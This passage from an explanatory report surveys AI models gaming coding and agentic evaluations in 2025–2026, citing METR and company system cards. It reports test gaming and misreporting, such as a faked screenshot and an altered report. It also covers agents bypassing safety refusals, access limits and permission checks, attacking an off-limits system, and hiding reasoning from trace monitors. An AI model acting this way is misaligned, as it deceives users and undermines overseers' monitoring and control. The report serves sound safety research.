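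This result fits the idea that GPT-5 treats passing the tests as the task unless told otherwise. The idea fits the SWE-bench results less well, since GPT-5's cheating rate there was still 54% under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones. This may be partly because the set-up prompted the model for another attempt after each failure, so a model that stopped and explained the problem received more failed tests.

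The researchers then let models end the run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. As with unanswerable questions, the OpenAI models were much more likely to respond appropriately when there was an accepted way to decline.

Some passes may also have been honest mistakes. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The model followed the test and explained that this preserved compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

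### The record in 2026

Newer models did not cheat steadily less. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

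According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents, and 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished its work. Another accidentally saw a correct answer, then changed its report to make its own result look less suspicious. An analysis of that agent's internal activity found features associated with avoiding suspicion.

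Concealment is hard to explain if a model's disapproval has no effect on its behavior, because here the likely objection seems to have changed what the agent did. But the agent planned around the objection rather than treating it as a reason against the conduct, and it may have been tracking what a reviewer would notice more than what the user wanted.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The test was meant to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.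 METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI took a sustained interest in how their evaluation was scored.

Anthropic's models had meanwhile improved on some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When told not to cheat, they did so on 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures would fit a set of only 40 problems, in which case the models differed by three problems without the instruction. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the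 instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

### A sharp fall in September

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort:

| Conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
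| Sought a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system that held the answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The third test separates the score from the task most clearly. OpenAI chose extremely hard security problems and planted a second copy of the answer somewhere the model had no permission to attack. A model acting only to maximize its score would have had a strong reason to go after that copy. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately and failed the rest without touching the planted copy.

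Astra might have recognised the trap. It often wrote about whether the task was deliberately impossible, but OpenAI reports that it was Sol that reasoned about the trap itself. That counts somewhat against this explanation, though Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there.

That change in the traces matters more for the coding result. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, and a monitor judged their conduct from their traces. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if Astra's traces reveal less, the monitor may have missed more misconduct. Astra also showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks where either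 model showed such signs were excluded, so recognition that appears in the trace doesn't explain the improvement.

METR had warned about this kind of ambiguity before Astra's release. It found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, because OpenAI could detect it, but said that a much lower rate in later models might be more concerning if they had learned to avoid detection. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* is more sceptical, arguing that the largest reductions were in areas related to the July incident and that more realistic settings still showed comparable misalignment. The office-work result partly answers this, since the rate fell by more than four-fifths, but with the default confirmation policy it fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%.

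OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It taught Astra to apply its behavioural guidelines to varied examples, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in other tasks. OpenAI says it did not build training environments specifically for the planted-answer test, so good results there suggest that what the model learned carried over to a new situation. The penalties also act as a stricter verifier, so the improvement is what we would expect from the controlled experiments. OpenAI does not report how much each change contributed.

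Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a smaller and more mixed improvement. The model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It bypassed a restriction or disabled permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that it did so to finish the user's task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low.

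### What the record leaves out

Rogero finds no consistent relationship between capability and cheating across the surveyed studies, and some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, so a lower measured rate of cheating on complex work could mean either less cheating or less detection.

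The published cases are also not a representative sample. Evaluators look for behavior that seems alarming and often choose tasks that provoke it, so rates on those tasks are a poor guide to ordinary use. Developers decide which internal incidents to share. METR says that OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on Sol and could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, but that the review did not change the conclusions.

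Outsiders also cannot attribute these models' conduct to rewards for correct answers. OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in its published constitution, but neither company says in these accounts which rewards the models received or in what proportion. Sol and Astra differ in much more than how they were graded. As with the model behind the Riemann proof, outsiders have no version of either model from before reinforcement learning to compare it with.
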